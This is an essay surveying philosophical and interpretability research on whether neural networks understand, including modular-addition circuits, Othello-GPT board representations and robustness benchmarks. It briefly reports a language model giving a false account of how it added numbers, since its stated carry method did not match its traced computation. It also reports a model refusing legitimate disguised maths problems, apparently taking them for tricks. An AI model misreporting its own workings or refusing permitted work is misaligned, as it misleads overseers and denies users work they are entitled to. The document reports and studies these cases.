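To find out whether the cow network relies on cows or grass, we can show it photographs with one but not the other. If it answers "cow" to an empty meadow and not to a cow on a beach, it relies on grass. If it does the reverse, it relies on something about the cow, though perhaps only its black and white patches, and we would need further photographs to test those separately from the rest of the animal.

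Some properties always occur together. Every polygon with three sides has three angles, so no drawing can show whether a network that recognises triangles uses sides or angles. Fodor argued that a history of selection can't distinguish such properties either. But the network may have a state that counts corners and none that counts sides, and intervening on the corner count could reveal this. Researchers could also test the cow network by suppressing its supposed grass signal, without needing unusual photographs.

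Landau and Keren criticise the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a bold inference that researchers have drawn without such interventions. Its supporters found that larger and better networks organise their inputs in increasingly similar ways, and suggested that the networks are approaching a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that two networks can organise their inputs alike without anything fixing what their states represent. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that much of the similarity disappeared once they allowed for the greater number of chance correlations in larger networks. Landau and Keren conclude that researchers need to trace what a state does inside the network.

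New cases and interventions can establish which property a network's answers depend on within the range researchers test. They don't settle whether the network's state represents a distant thing or only the more immediate signal of it. Dretske discusses ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which guide them down towards mud with little oxygen. If somebody holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We can say that the magnets misrepresented where the oxygen was, or that they correctly represented the direction of the magnetic field. Similarly, the cow network's state might represent cows or only a certain pattern of pixels. We can't use a photograph to decide between these, because every cow reaches the network as a pattern of pixels.

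Dretske answered that a state represents the more distant thing if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it. The case that a network represents cows is stronger if it recognises them from photographs, descriptions and recordings of mooing than if it uses photographs alone. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death. The list of ways to detect the thing is then complete, and the state might mean only "anything on this list". A network's list could be complete much earlier, when engineers stop changing its weights.

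### Contact with the world

Everything a language model learns about cows might come from text. In 1990 Harnad argued that the symbols in a computer program mean nothing to the program unless something connects them to the world. He compared this problem, known as the symbol grounding problem, to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more symbols you can't read. Chacón Sartori (2026) says in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that language models have a version of the problem, because statistical patterns in text shape their outputs without any causal contact with the things the text describes.

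Some philosophers reply that a state can get its meaning from its connections to other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Chinese Room gives the example of a state that represents kiwis because of its links to "bird" and "flightless". The Chinese dictionary is a problem for this view, since it is full of such links and you still can't read it. Other philosophers accept that meaning needs a causal link to the world but allow the link to be indirect. You can think about Julius Caesar even though you have only read about him. People wrote about cows partly because they had seen cows, so a model trained on their writing has a causal link to cows too. A critic will answer that you already understood words like "man" and "army" from experience before you read about Caesar, whereas a model trained only on text has no such experience.

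This objection doesn't apply to every network. The cow network receives images produced partly by light from real cows, and a robot could act on cows and receive feedback from the results. Searle answers the robot reply by saying that a camera would only supply more symbols, but then he is no longer asking for contact with the world. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the grounding challenge fails against language models as well, though they claim only that the models' internal states can be true or false of the world, which is less than full understanding.

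Chacón Sartori avoids the question of inner experience by calling an explanation grounded if the cause it gives predicts the changes that researchers can observe. In experiments on tuning software, when the real causes were hard to observe, language models often succeeded but gave the wrong reasons. When the causes were easier to observe, the models often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. So a model can give a grounded explanation without being able to act on it.

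### Conscious experience

Some people think understanding requires consciousness, so they would deny that a network understood anything even if it had a body, a long history of correction and accurate states that guided everything it did. Searle distinguishes the original intentionality of a thought from the derived intentionality of a written sentence, which is about something only because somebody interprets it. He holds that only states that are or could become conscious have original intentionality. A sleeping person can therefore understand addition, because she could wake up and think about it. In his view, a computer's states have only derived intentionality, as the sentence does.

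This demand is appealing because understanding seems to involve something being clear *to* somebody. When a pupil sees why she has to carry the one, something changes for her. In *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, Šekrst (2026) similarly says that a student who learns from a mistake is aware of the principles involved and fits the mistake into what she already understands, while correction in an AI system seems mechanical, like adjusting the numbers in a formula. But the changes in the student's nerve cells are mechanical too, so Šekrst's contrast depends on the student's awareness.

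Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He thought that we attribute beliefs to people, animals and machines alike because doing so helps us predict them, and that Searle had confused having a meaningful state with being aware of its meaning. Dretske and others hold that a state can carry information about the world even if nobody interprets it. On their view, being conscious of a state's meaning is a further step, which requires the state to have a meaning already.

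David Chalmers takes consciousness more seriously but doubts that it requires living cells. He imagines replacing someone's nerve cells one at a time with circuits that do exactly the same work. It is hard to believe that the person's experience would vanish at some point while they went on talking as before. If this argument works, a machine organised like a brain could be conscious. The argument gives much less reason to think that a chatbot is conscious, because a chatbot isn't organised like a brain.

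The theories that give meaning to a network's states don't meet this demand, and most aren't meant to. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on teleological theories notes that they usually aren't about how we grasp meanings or are conscious of them. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise focus on theories that explain representation through physical processes, and say it is hard to know whether an AI system could have the kind of experience other theories require.

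Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness can accept every finding about circuits and still say that the network understands nothing. Suppose researchers find a circuit that adds, show that it works for numbers that weren't in the network's training data, and change its answers exactly as they predicted by altering a single state. They have shown what the state tracks and how it affects the answers. But the person who requires consciousness denies that tracking and control are enough without experience, and changing an answer doesn't show whether the network experiences anything.

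Findings about nerve cells also describe what states track and what they do, so by these critics' standard, neuroscience alone wouldn't show that people understand anything either. Each of us knows our own experience directly, and we assume that other people have experience too because they are so much like us. A critic who denies that networks have it has to say which differences from us matter. Searle answered that brains have causal powers that running a program can't reproduce, but he never specified what they are. Finding more circuits in a network wouldn't change the critic's mind, but a well-supported theory of which physical systems are conscious could.

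## What has been found inside trained networks

Circuits matter much more to people who think understanding means having an internal model, because they want to know what happens in a network between the question and the answer. The network might carry out a computation that fits the subject, apply many rules of thumb that each cover some cases, or rely on something that has little to do with the subject. Researchers have found evidence of each, and sometimes of more than one in the same network.

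### Addition on a circle

The most complete account is of a network that adds on a clock face. On an ordinary clock 8 + 7 = 3, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used a clock with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, on which 100 + 20 = 7. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the new ones. After about 10,000 training steps, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call late jumps like this grokking, and Alethea Power and colleagues had reported them in 2022.

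Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It gives each number a position on a circle and adds by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. These angles add up to 450°, a full turn plus 90°, which is the position of 3.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It represents each position by the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

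cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

The cosine and sine are −0.5 and −0.87 for 8, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 7. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90°. The network then scores each possible answer c as cos(a + b − c), which is highest when c is at the same position as the sum. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

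The right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, and with 113 numbers on the clock the difference would be tiny. The network avoids this problem by using several circles at once. Suppose a second circle turns 150° for each hour, which puts 3 and 4 far apart. On this circle 2 and 4 score −0.87, so their total over both circles is 0, while the total for 3 is 2. No wrong answer totals more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five circles. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

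Several interventions support this account. Of the network's 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a formula for a single circle. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those units' activity with the formulas' values, the error rose by 3% and accuracy stayed the same. Deleting any one of the five circles' contributions to the final scores made the error much larger. Deleting everything except those five contributions reduced the error by 70%.

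This computation matches the structure of modular arithmetic. The network represents numbers that wrap round as points on a circle, and raising either input by one always turns the result by the same angle. The method also works for thousands of sums that were not in its training data, which is what Beckmann and Queloz require of principled understanding. Nobody teaches addition this way, but an internal model can capture the structure of arithmetic without following a person's method.

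### How the general method replaced the memorised answers

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they looked back through training to see when it appeared. At each point they measured how well the network would do if its scores came only from the five circles, and how badly it would do on the training sums without them. They found three phases in training.

During the first 1,400 steps the network memorised the training sums. Removing the five circles had no effect because the network wasn't using them.

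From step 1,400 to step 9,400, the network was switching from its memorised answers to rotation, although it still got the training sums right and the new ones wrong. Over these steps, the circles alone gave better and better answers, and removing them did more and more damage to the answers on the training sums.

From step 9,400 to step 14,000, the network lost its memorised answers and its accuracy on new sums jumped. Weight decay probably caused this. It is a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error. Rotation needs less total weight than memorised sums do, so weight decay removed the memorised sums. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that accuracy on new sums had not risen earlier because the memorised part added noise that drowned out the general method's answer.

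Losing the memorised answers in the third phase turned thousands of wrong answers into right ones only because the network had already developed a working method over about 8,000 training steps. If weight decay had removed the memorised answers at step 1,400, the network would have had little left to answer with. A defender of the elimination argument who saw only the test results would miss this earlier development and find the third phase encouraging.

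The memorised answers were right for every training sum, and the training program never scored the new sums on which they caused errors. They disappeared because they took up more weight than rotation did. So in this network, training did more than remove routes to wrong answers. It built a general method and then removed the memorised answers.

The three phases don't always occur. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or some other pressure towards simplicity, and when they gave the network enough training sums, it improved on those and on new sums at the same time.

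Defenders can still ask whether the circles were in the random weights from the start, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly supports them. He, Wang and colleagues trained a network with 512 hidden units to add on a clock with 23 numbers. Any set of random weights can be described as a mixture of waves, and here each unit starts with a mixture of 11, one for each circle it might end up using. All 11 grow during training. The wave that comes to dominate a unit is usually one that is already fairly strong and whose input and output weights are already nearly in step, because such a wave grows faster and faster.

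Chance therefore decides which circle each unit will use. But the network can't add until training amplifies the winning wave and brings its two halves into step. When He and colleagues held back a quarter of the sums from training, weight decay also pruned the losing waves from each unit while the winner was still growing. Both the growth and the pruning helped the network answer new sums.

He and colleagues also explain how the units work together. Each unit raises the score of the right answer but adds noise that depends on its own wave. If the units' waves are evenly spread, most of the noise cancels, much as individual biases can cancel in a large vote. In a slightly idealised version of the network, two false peaks remain at twice each input, about half as high as the true one. For 8 + 7, the network scores 15 highest but also raises the scores of 14 and 16. Arithmetic gives no reason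 to score 16 above 17, so even this orderly method has a quirk that comes from the network.

### When a method looks more disorderly than it is

Researchers soon found networks that did clock-face addition differently. Some took the average of the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles, a method the researchers called the "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock". Small changes to the training settings could determine which method a network learned, and some networks used both. Networks seemed to have no single way of solving even this simple task.

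McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose the answer to a sum on a 91-number clock leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the answer to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. In the networks, each group of units similarly gives higher scores to a set of answers, though less sharply, and the right answer is the one that scores highly in every group. The number of groups a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock.

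This strategy also reaches an answer by ruling out others, but it does so each time the network answers a question, and the two numbers in the question determine which ones it rules out. It is more like Maya using a departure board to rule out platforms than like an operator throwing away beads.

Networks can also learn multiplication on a clock face, which they do by turning it into addition. Researchers who first looked for waves in these networks found every possible frequency, which suggested a less intelligible method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this apparent disorder to the tool they used, which suits addition but not multiplication. With a more suitable tool, only a few frequencies stand out.

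The trick, as with logarithms, is to turn multiplication into addition. On a clock with 7 numbers, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, add their positions in this list. 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, so the answer is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, because 12 is 5 more than 7. A network that rearranges its numbers in this order can reuse the rotation method. A network that seems to contain only a patchwork may therefore look simpler under a different description.

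### A board that nobody showed the network

Many subjects change over time, and a network that models one has to keep its model up to date. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Emergent World Representations* with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

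Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as C5 or D6. The model had no information about the board, colours or rules, and its only task was to predict the next move. In new games its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It hadn't simply memorised games, since the illegal-move rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues left out of the training data every game that began with C5, about a quarter of all possible games.

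Researchers looked for a board inside the network using a probe, a small separate program trained to predict some property from a network's internal activity. This probe predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. At the layer where it did best, it got 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with roughly 26% for the same kind of probe trained on an untrained network.

Reading a property out of a network doesn't show that the network uses it. The list of moves determines the board position, so a powerful enough probe could compute the position from any record of the moves inside the network. Even if the network computes the position itself, it may not use the result to produce its answers.

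Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, studied networks learning to add on a 31-number clock. They found that the hidden units carried the information needed for right answers before the rest of the network made good use of it. At intervals during training, they fitted a separate set of output weights to the hidden units, using only the training sums, and never put these weights into the network. In each of 20 runs, the separate weights reached 90% accuracy on new sums more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output weights did. A researcher who tested only the separate weights would have credited the network with an ability it didn't yet have.

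Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's activity partway through its computation until the probe's reading changed, for example from a white disc to a black one, and then let the network continue. If the network used the board that the probe read, its predicted moves should be the legal ones for the altered position. They nearly always were, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. The interventions worked just as well for positions that can't arise in a legal game, which the network can't have learned from examples.

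Beckmann and Queloz compare this to a crow that listens to people playing Othello and calls out legal moves. If you then found two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matched the current position, you would suspect that the crow was keeping track of the game. If you moved a seed and the crow's calls changed to match, you would be fairly sure.

Later work strengthened the evidence. Li and colleagues had needed a more complicated probe because simple ones got more than 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that those simple probes failed because they were trained to detect black and white discs. The network instead labels discs "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of whoever moves next, so the labels swap after every move. A simple probe for these labels was right about 99.6%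 of the time, and because such a probe does little computation, its accuracy is due mostly to the network. Adding one fixed pattern of activity was now enough to change a disc's owner, and another pattern removed a disc. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with accuracies of up to 99%.

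The network works out the board in a much less orderly way. In 2024 Lin and colleagues found a unit that applies a rule to one small part of the board. If a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the unit pushes the network towards labelling B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, whereas a person would learn one rule for flipping discs and use it everywhere. The unit's rule can also be wrong, for instance when one of the discs belongs to the other player, and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

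Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched systematically for such rules. In one layer of 2,048 units, short rules about the board described the activity of 913 fairly well. Many of these units respond when a particular line of discs makes a particular move legal. To test whether the network uses them, the researchers switched off the units for one line, then compared positions where that line made the move legal with positions where a different line did. For moves outside the squares near the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second. This suggests that the units do roughly what their rules describe, but that the network could usually still find the move without them.

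The patchwork may partly result from the network's design. A person updates the board after each move and starts from the updated board next time. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't do this, because it would need a layer for every move, and it has eight layers while a game can have 60 moves. They also found that late in the game it often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Yet changing its internal representation of the board still changed its moves at that stage, so it seems to use more than one method.

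Othello-GPT has an internal model of the game by most reasonable standards, since its internal state matches the board and controls its moves. It builds that model from hundreds of local rules, none of which amounts to the rule of the game. Freeborn's idea of fractured understanding describes the network better than simply saying that it does or doesn't understand Othello.

### How a language model adds, and how it says it adds

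Toy networks are easy to study because each is trained on only one task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's publicly released language model. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, traced how the stand-in's features affected one another, and checked the results by intervening in the original model.

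When the model adds 36 and 59, it follows two paths at once. One estimates the answer at around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues found that the last-digit features were also active outside sums, for example when the model had to predict the year in a journal citation.

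The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the one, and then added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but nothing in the traced computation matched it. The model probably learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to add because adding helped it predict text. Its explanation correctly describes how to add, and might earn full marks on a test that treats understanding as an ability, but it doesn't describe what the model had just done. Anyone who uses a model's explanations as evidence of its internal methods has to check them against the computation itself.

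The same study found planning in rhymed verse. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were active before it had written any of that line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the idea of "green", it wrote a line ending in that word. The model was trained to predict one token at a time, but here it chose the last word of the line first and then wrote a line that led to it. This evidence is limited because the tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the stand-in never captures everything the model does.

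The way the model adds 36 and 59 is hard to classify. The last-digit path adds the last digits and ignores the carry, which is a real part of arithmetic, but the model seems to use something like a lookup table to do it. The other path roughly estimates the sum. Together, the two paths produce the correct answer here, but nothing in them resembles a general procedure for adding numbers of any length.

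Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb and no general procedure. They examined the few units in several models that matter most for simple sums, and found that each one responds to some pattern in the numbers and raises the scores of answers that fit it. For instance, they classify one unit as responding when the result is between 4 and 6, and it raises the score of "5". For 36 + 59, one unit might raise the scores of answers in the nineties, another might raise the scores of answers that end in 5, and a third might respond because one of the numbers is between 50 and 60. No single unit computes the sum, but the right answer gets the highest score because more units raise its score than that of any other answer.

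Nikankin and colleagues found that combinations of these rules explain most of the models' accuracy on such problems. Switching off units whose rules fit a particular sum reduced accuracy on that sum more than switching off other units. In one model, they found that it already relied mainly on these rules of thumb early in training. So there is no sign here of a general method replacing what the model learned first, which Nanda and colleagues did see in clock arithmetic.

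This is strong evidence against assuming that a network that gets sums right has grasped the principle of addition. The clock-face network was trained only on addition, repeating the same few thousand sums under constant weight decay. In a language model's training data, sums appear only occasionally among billions of other passages, and a collection of rules that is usually right may reduce the model's errors enough that further training does little to replace it.

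A unit that responds when a result ends in 5 is weaker evidence for the elimination argument. It detects a property shared by thousands of sums, and training had to set many weights to produce it, so it isn't what remains after a wrong answer is removed. Defenders of the argument can say that a collection of such units doesn't amount to understanding addition, but that objection relies on what the network contains, not on how training produced it.

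### Accurate predictions without the law behind them

Freeborn's comparison of Brahe and Kepler raises the question of whether a network that predicts the paths of planets well has found why they move as they do. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a network trained to predict the paths of planets around their stars, which it did very accurately. According to Newton, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. This law explains all the orbits, so a network that had discovered it should easily learn to predict forces.

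Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the network a little further, on a small number of examples, to predict the force on a planet. Many possible laws fit a few examples, so the network's answers on new cases show which patterns it already tends to use. They then used a program to search for a formula that matched those answers. The formula bore no resemblance to Newton's law and differed for each sample of solar systems they tried, so the network had learned to continue an orbit without learning anything that worked like gravity.

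The network may still have had some model of the orbits. Kepler described planetary orbits correctly without the law of gravitation, decades before Newton explained them. The network may contain something like Kepler's ellipses, or it may contain a patchwork of rules for continuing curves. Vafa and colleagues tested for Newtonian mechanics, and their test shows what a network learns readily, not what each of its parts does. But the network predicted very well without the principle that a physicist would regard as central to the subject, which counts against the common claim that a system must understand a subject to predict it so well. The lack of that principle also matters in practice, since networks that did better on this kind of test, across several tasks, were also better at learning new tasks that depended on the same underlying structure.

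Two networks can produce the same output and differ greatly inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Akarsh Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. One set came from a website where, over many generations, visitors picked the pictures they liked best and the program made slightly altered copies of the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues trained the other set in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures. Each network only turns a position into a shade or colour, so they could display what every hidden unit contributed as its own picture.

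The networks from the website tended to divide the picture into sensible parts. Changing a single weight might open and close the skull's mouth and leave everything else in place. In the networks from ordinary training, a similar change usually distorted the skull in ways that no one would describe as changing one of its features. Information about one part was scattered over many units, and single units mixed information about several parts. Kumar, Clune and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation. They suspect that large models have it too, which could make them worse at generalising and at learning new things. They haven't shown that large models do, and drawing one picture is an unusual task because it doesn't reward a network for being easy to adapt.

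This comparison is awkward for both sides of the dispute. A network can produce good output without having an orderly model. Yet the more orderly networks came from variation and selection, in which people kept some pictures and passed over the rest, while the disorderly ones came from adjusting weights, which critics of the elimination argument describe as building. So we can't tell how well organised a network will be from whether the process that produced it mostly selects or mostly adjusts.

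### What single units do

All of these findings depend on dividing a network into parts that people can interpret, and the obvious parts are its units, or neurons. An image network may have a unit that is active only for pictures of cats. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (2018), Morcos and Barrett tested whether units like this are especially important by deleting units and measuring how much the network's performance fell. They were no more important than units that responded to a seemingly random mixture of things. A researcher who studied only the easily interpreted units would therefore have missed much of what the network did.

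They also deleted larger and larger groups of units from networks that had memorised their training images and from networks that could classify new ones. The deletions harmed the second kind much less. This fits better with a general method spread over many units, like the voting that He and colleagues describe, than with a store of separate answers.

A unit can also be easy to interpret without being part of a good model. The unit for a move to A4 in Othello and the unit that favours "5" are both easy to interpret, but each implements a rule of thumb.

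One way to make whole networks easier to read is to give them fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on computer code, keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting the rest to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. This method also adjusts the remaining weights, unlike the experiments that only delete random ones. For a given level of performance on simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models.

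One circuit determines whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects that a quotation mark has appeared, a second registers which kind it was, and a later part of the network copies this information to the end of the text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that the circuit could do the task with the rest of the model switched off, and that the model failed when they removed the circuit's few connections. The computation fits the task, because the right closing mark depends only on the opening one. Setting most of the model's weights to zero left a computation that produces the right answers and is small enough for people to follow.

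A second circuit is less reliable. It determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and checks whether the result is high enough, rather than counting the brackets. This works in short lists, but in a long list the same brackets make up a smaller share of the text, so the average falls. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues correctly predicted from the circuit that if a list inside another was long enough, the model would close only one of them.

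## Whether correct answers hold up on unfamiliar questions

Anyone could have found the same mistake without looking inside that network, by giving it enough long lists. Most evidence about chatbots also comes from questioning them, which anyone can do, because few people can inspect the models. According to Freeborn, people tend to draw opposite conclusions from the results. When a model succeeds, they ask how it could do that without understanding, and when it fails, they ask how it could get that wrong if it understood anything.

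### What each side should expect

If the human never plays a certain opening while the hexapawn machine is learning, the boxes for that opening keep all their beads, and the machine moves as randomly there as it did on the first day. If training a network only removed the errors that came up, then on questions where it was never corrected, the network should do as badly as it did before training. The adding network has 199 possible answers, so it would get about one in 200 of the held-back sums right. If training taught it something general about addition, it should get most of them right.

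Networks often do far better than chance on held-back cases, as the clock-face network did. Defenders of the elimination argument can reply that the routes left after training are general. But unless they say which cases those routes should work on, no result could count against their argument. They could reasonably answer that the routes work only on cases much like the corrected ones, which would make very unfamiliar cases the most informative. Their opponents should also say which failures would change their minds, since nobody's understanding carries over to everything.

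People who understand a subject still make mistakes in it. Someone who understands multiplication may get 47 × 86 wrong in her head, and psychologists have found that irrelevant information in a problem makes some children and adults less accurate. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that it is odd to test models on problems that most people couldn't reason through without flaws. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the subject, such as refusing to answer or reaching a limit on output length.

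A correct answer can also mislead if the training data contained the question or something close to it. *BenchChecker* (2026) compares models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, before and after removing bugs that may have appeared in their training data. The difference was 42.5% for models released in 2023 and 5.2% for models released in 2025. On bugs that take a programmer between 15 minutes and an hour, it fell from 55.8% to almost nothing. Previous exposure to the same bugs therefore contributes much less to recent models' scores, though a new bug may still resemble thousands of old ones.

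### Shortcuts that ordinary tests missed

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found in 1907 that the horse was reacting to small movements people made when it reached the right number, and that it couldn't answer correctly when the questioner didn't know the answer.

Image networks have done much the same. Lapuschkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that one network recognised horses partly by a source tag printed on many of the horse pictures. When they added the tag to a picture of a car, the network classified the car as a horse. In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, which was a useful clue because pneumonia was far more common in one system than in another. In three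 of five comparisons, the networks did worse on X-rays from outside hospitals.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found in 2019 that language networks used a shortcut when judging whether one sentence follows from another. The networks tended to answer yes if the two sentences used the same words. A network that does this will label "The doctor paid the actor" as following from "The actor paid the doctor".

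All these networks passed ordinary tests because the examples held back for testing contained the same clues as the training examples. The shortcuts rarely led to errors, so training rarely corrected them, as a defender of the elimination argument would expect. But each network learned one task from a fairly narrow set of examples, whereas language models train on text so varied that many accidental clues no longer predict the right answer.

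Some misleading clues still remain. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on the results of policy studies. In one famous experiment, daycare centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. The models were right about this case only 39% of the time, and many people would guess wrong too. If the models were simply recalling well-known results, they should have done better on frequently cited studies, but the number of citations made no detectable difference. Their accuracy depended instead on whether the result was intuitive. The models seem to have erred by taking a shortcut, giving the plausible answer instead of the true one, rather than by lacking a stored result.

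### Familiar problems with small changes

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from a popular school mathematics test into templates and made 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. They tested more than 20 models on these versions. Changing the names made little difference, but changing the numbers lowered the models' scores. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the altered ones, perhaps because some of the originals had been in the training data.

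They also thought it mattered that a model's score varied from one set of 100 problems to the next, by more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. Luck can explain variation this large. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each problem right, independently of the others, its score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points. Its best and worst scores across 50 sets would then typically differ by about 18 points. Luck doesn't explain, however, why so many models did better on the original problems.

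The largest drops in accuracy came from adding a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. One small model's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and even o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time, did significantly worse. Showing models eight worked versions of the same problem usually didn't help. The mistake seems to come from a rule of thumb, since a phrase such as "but five of them" often signals subtraction in school problems.

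*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this experiment with leading models of 2026. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple hadn't released their irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. Accuracy fell almost exactly as much as in the original study. Two auditors, one of which was GPT-5.5, then checked whether each clause was irrelevant. One kept 12% of the problems and the other kept 36%. On the problems that either auditor kept, the drop was statistically indistinguishable from zero. So most of the drop may have come from clauses that could reasonably change the answer. This result is favorable to the models but not conclusive, because the auditors often disagreed, a small drop is hard to detect in the few problems that remained, and clauses written by a model may be easier to ignore than Apple's.

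Other changes still cause errors. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways and with increasing severity, which gave 4,473 tests. The four models tested were older ones, including o4-mini and GPT-4o mini. The stronger models coped well with rewording, misspellings and odd formatting, but all four did badly when the prompt contained conflicting instructions or the problem had an impossible premise. If a boy ate 12 of his 8 apples, for example, they calculated an answer instead of objecting. They usually objected when a problem left out essential information. School problems almost always have an answer, so training would seldom have penalised a model for calculating one. The results on impossible premises therefore fit the elimination argument better than the results on rewording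 do.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses a harsher test that disguises the whole problem. It rewrites problems from the AIME competition in 13 ways, such as spelling every word backwards, mixing the words of two problems together or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. The mathematics stays the same, and the prompt explains how to undo the disguise where necessary. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Models whose weights anyone can download lost up to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, perhaps because its safety filters flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to trick it.

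Many of these failures probably have little to do with mathematics. A language model receives text as tokens, not separate letters, so rearranged letters are hard for it to read. When the text of the 2024 problems ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of them. When the same text ran up and down the columns, it solved 65%, though its grasp of the mathematics can't have changed.

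*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of leading models doing worse on olympiad-style problems after researchers reword the problems, move them to a different setting or add a distraction. Because these examples were selected, they show that such failures happen but not how often. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues look for the same weakness using natural variations of much simpler problems.

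### Explaining a concept and then using it

Understanding as an ability includes both explaining a concept and applying it, and a person who can explain a concept can usually apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is true of seven language models, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to judge whether examples fitted a concept, write examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

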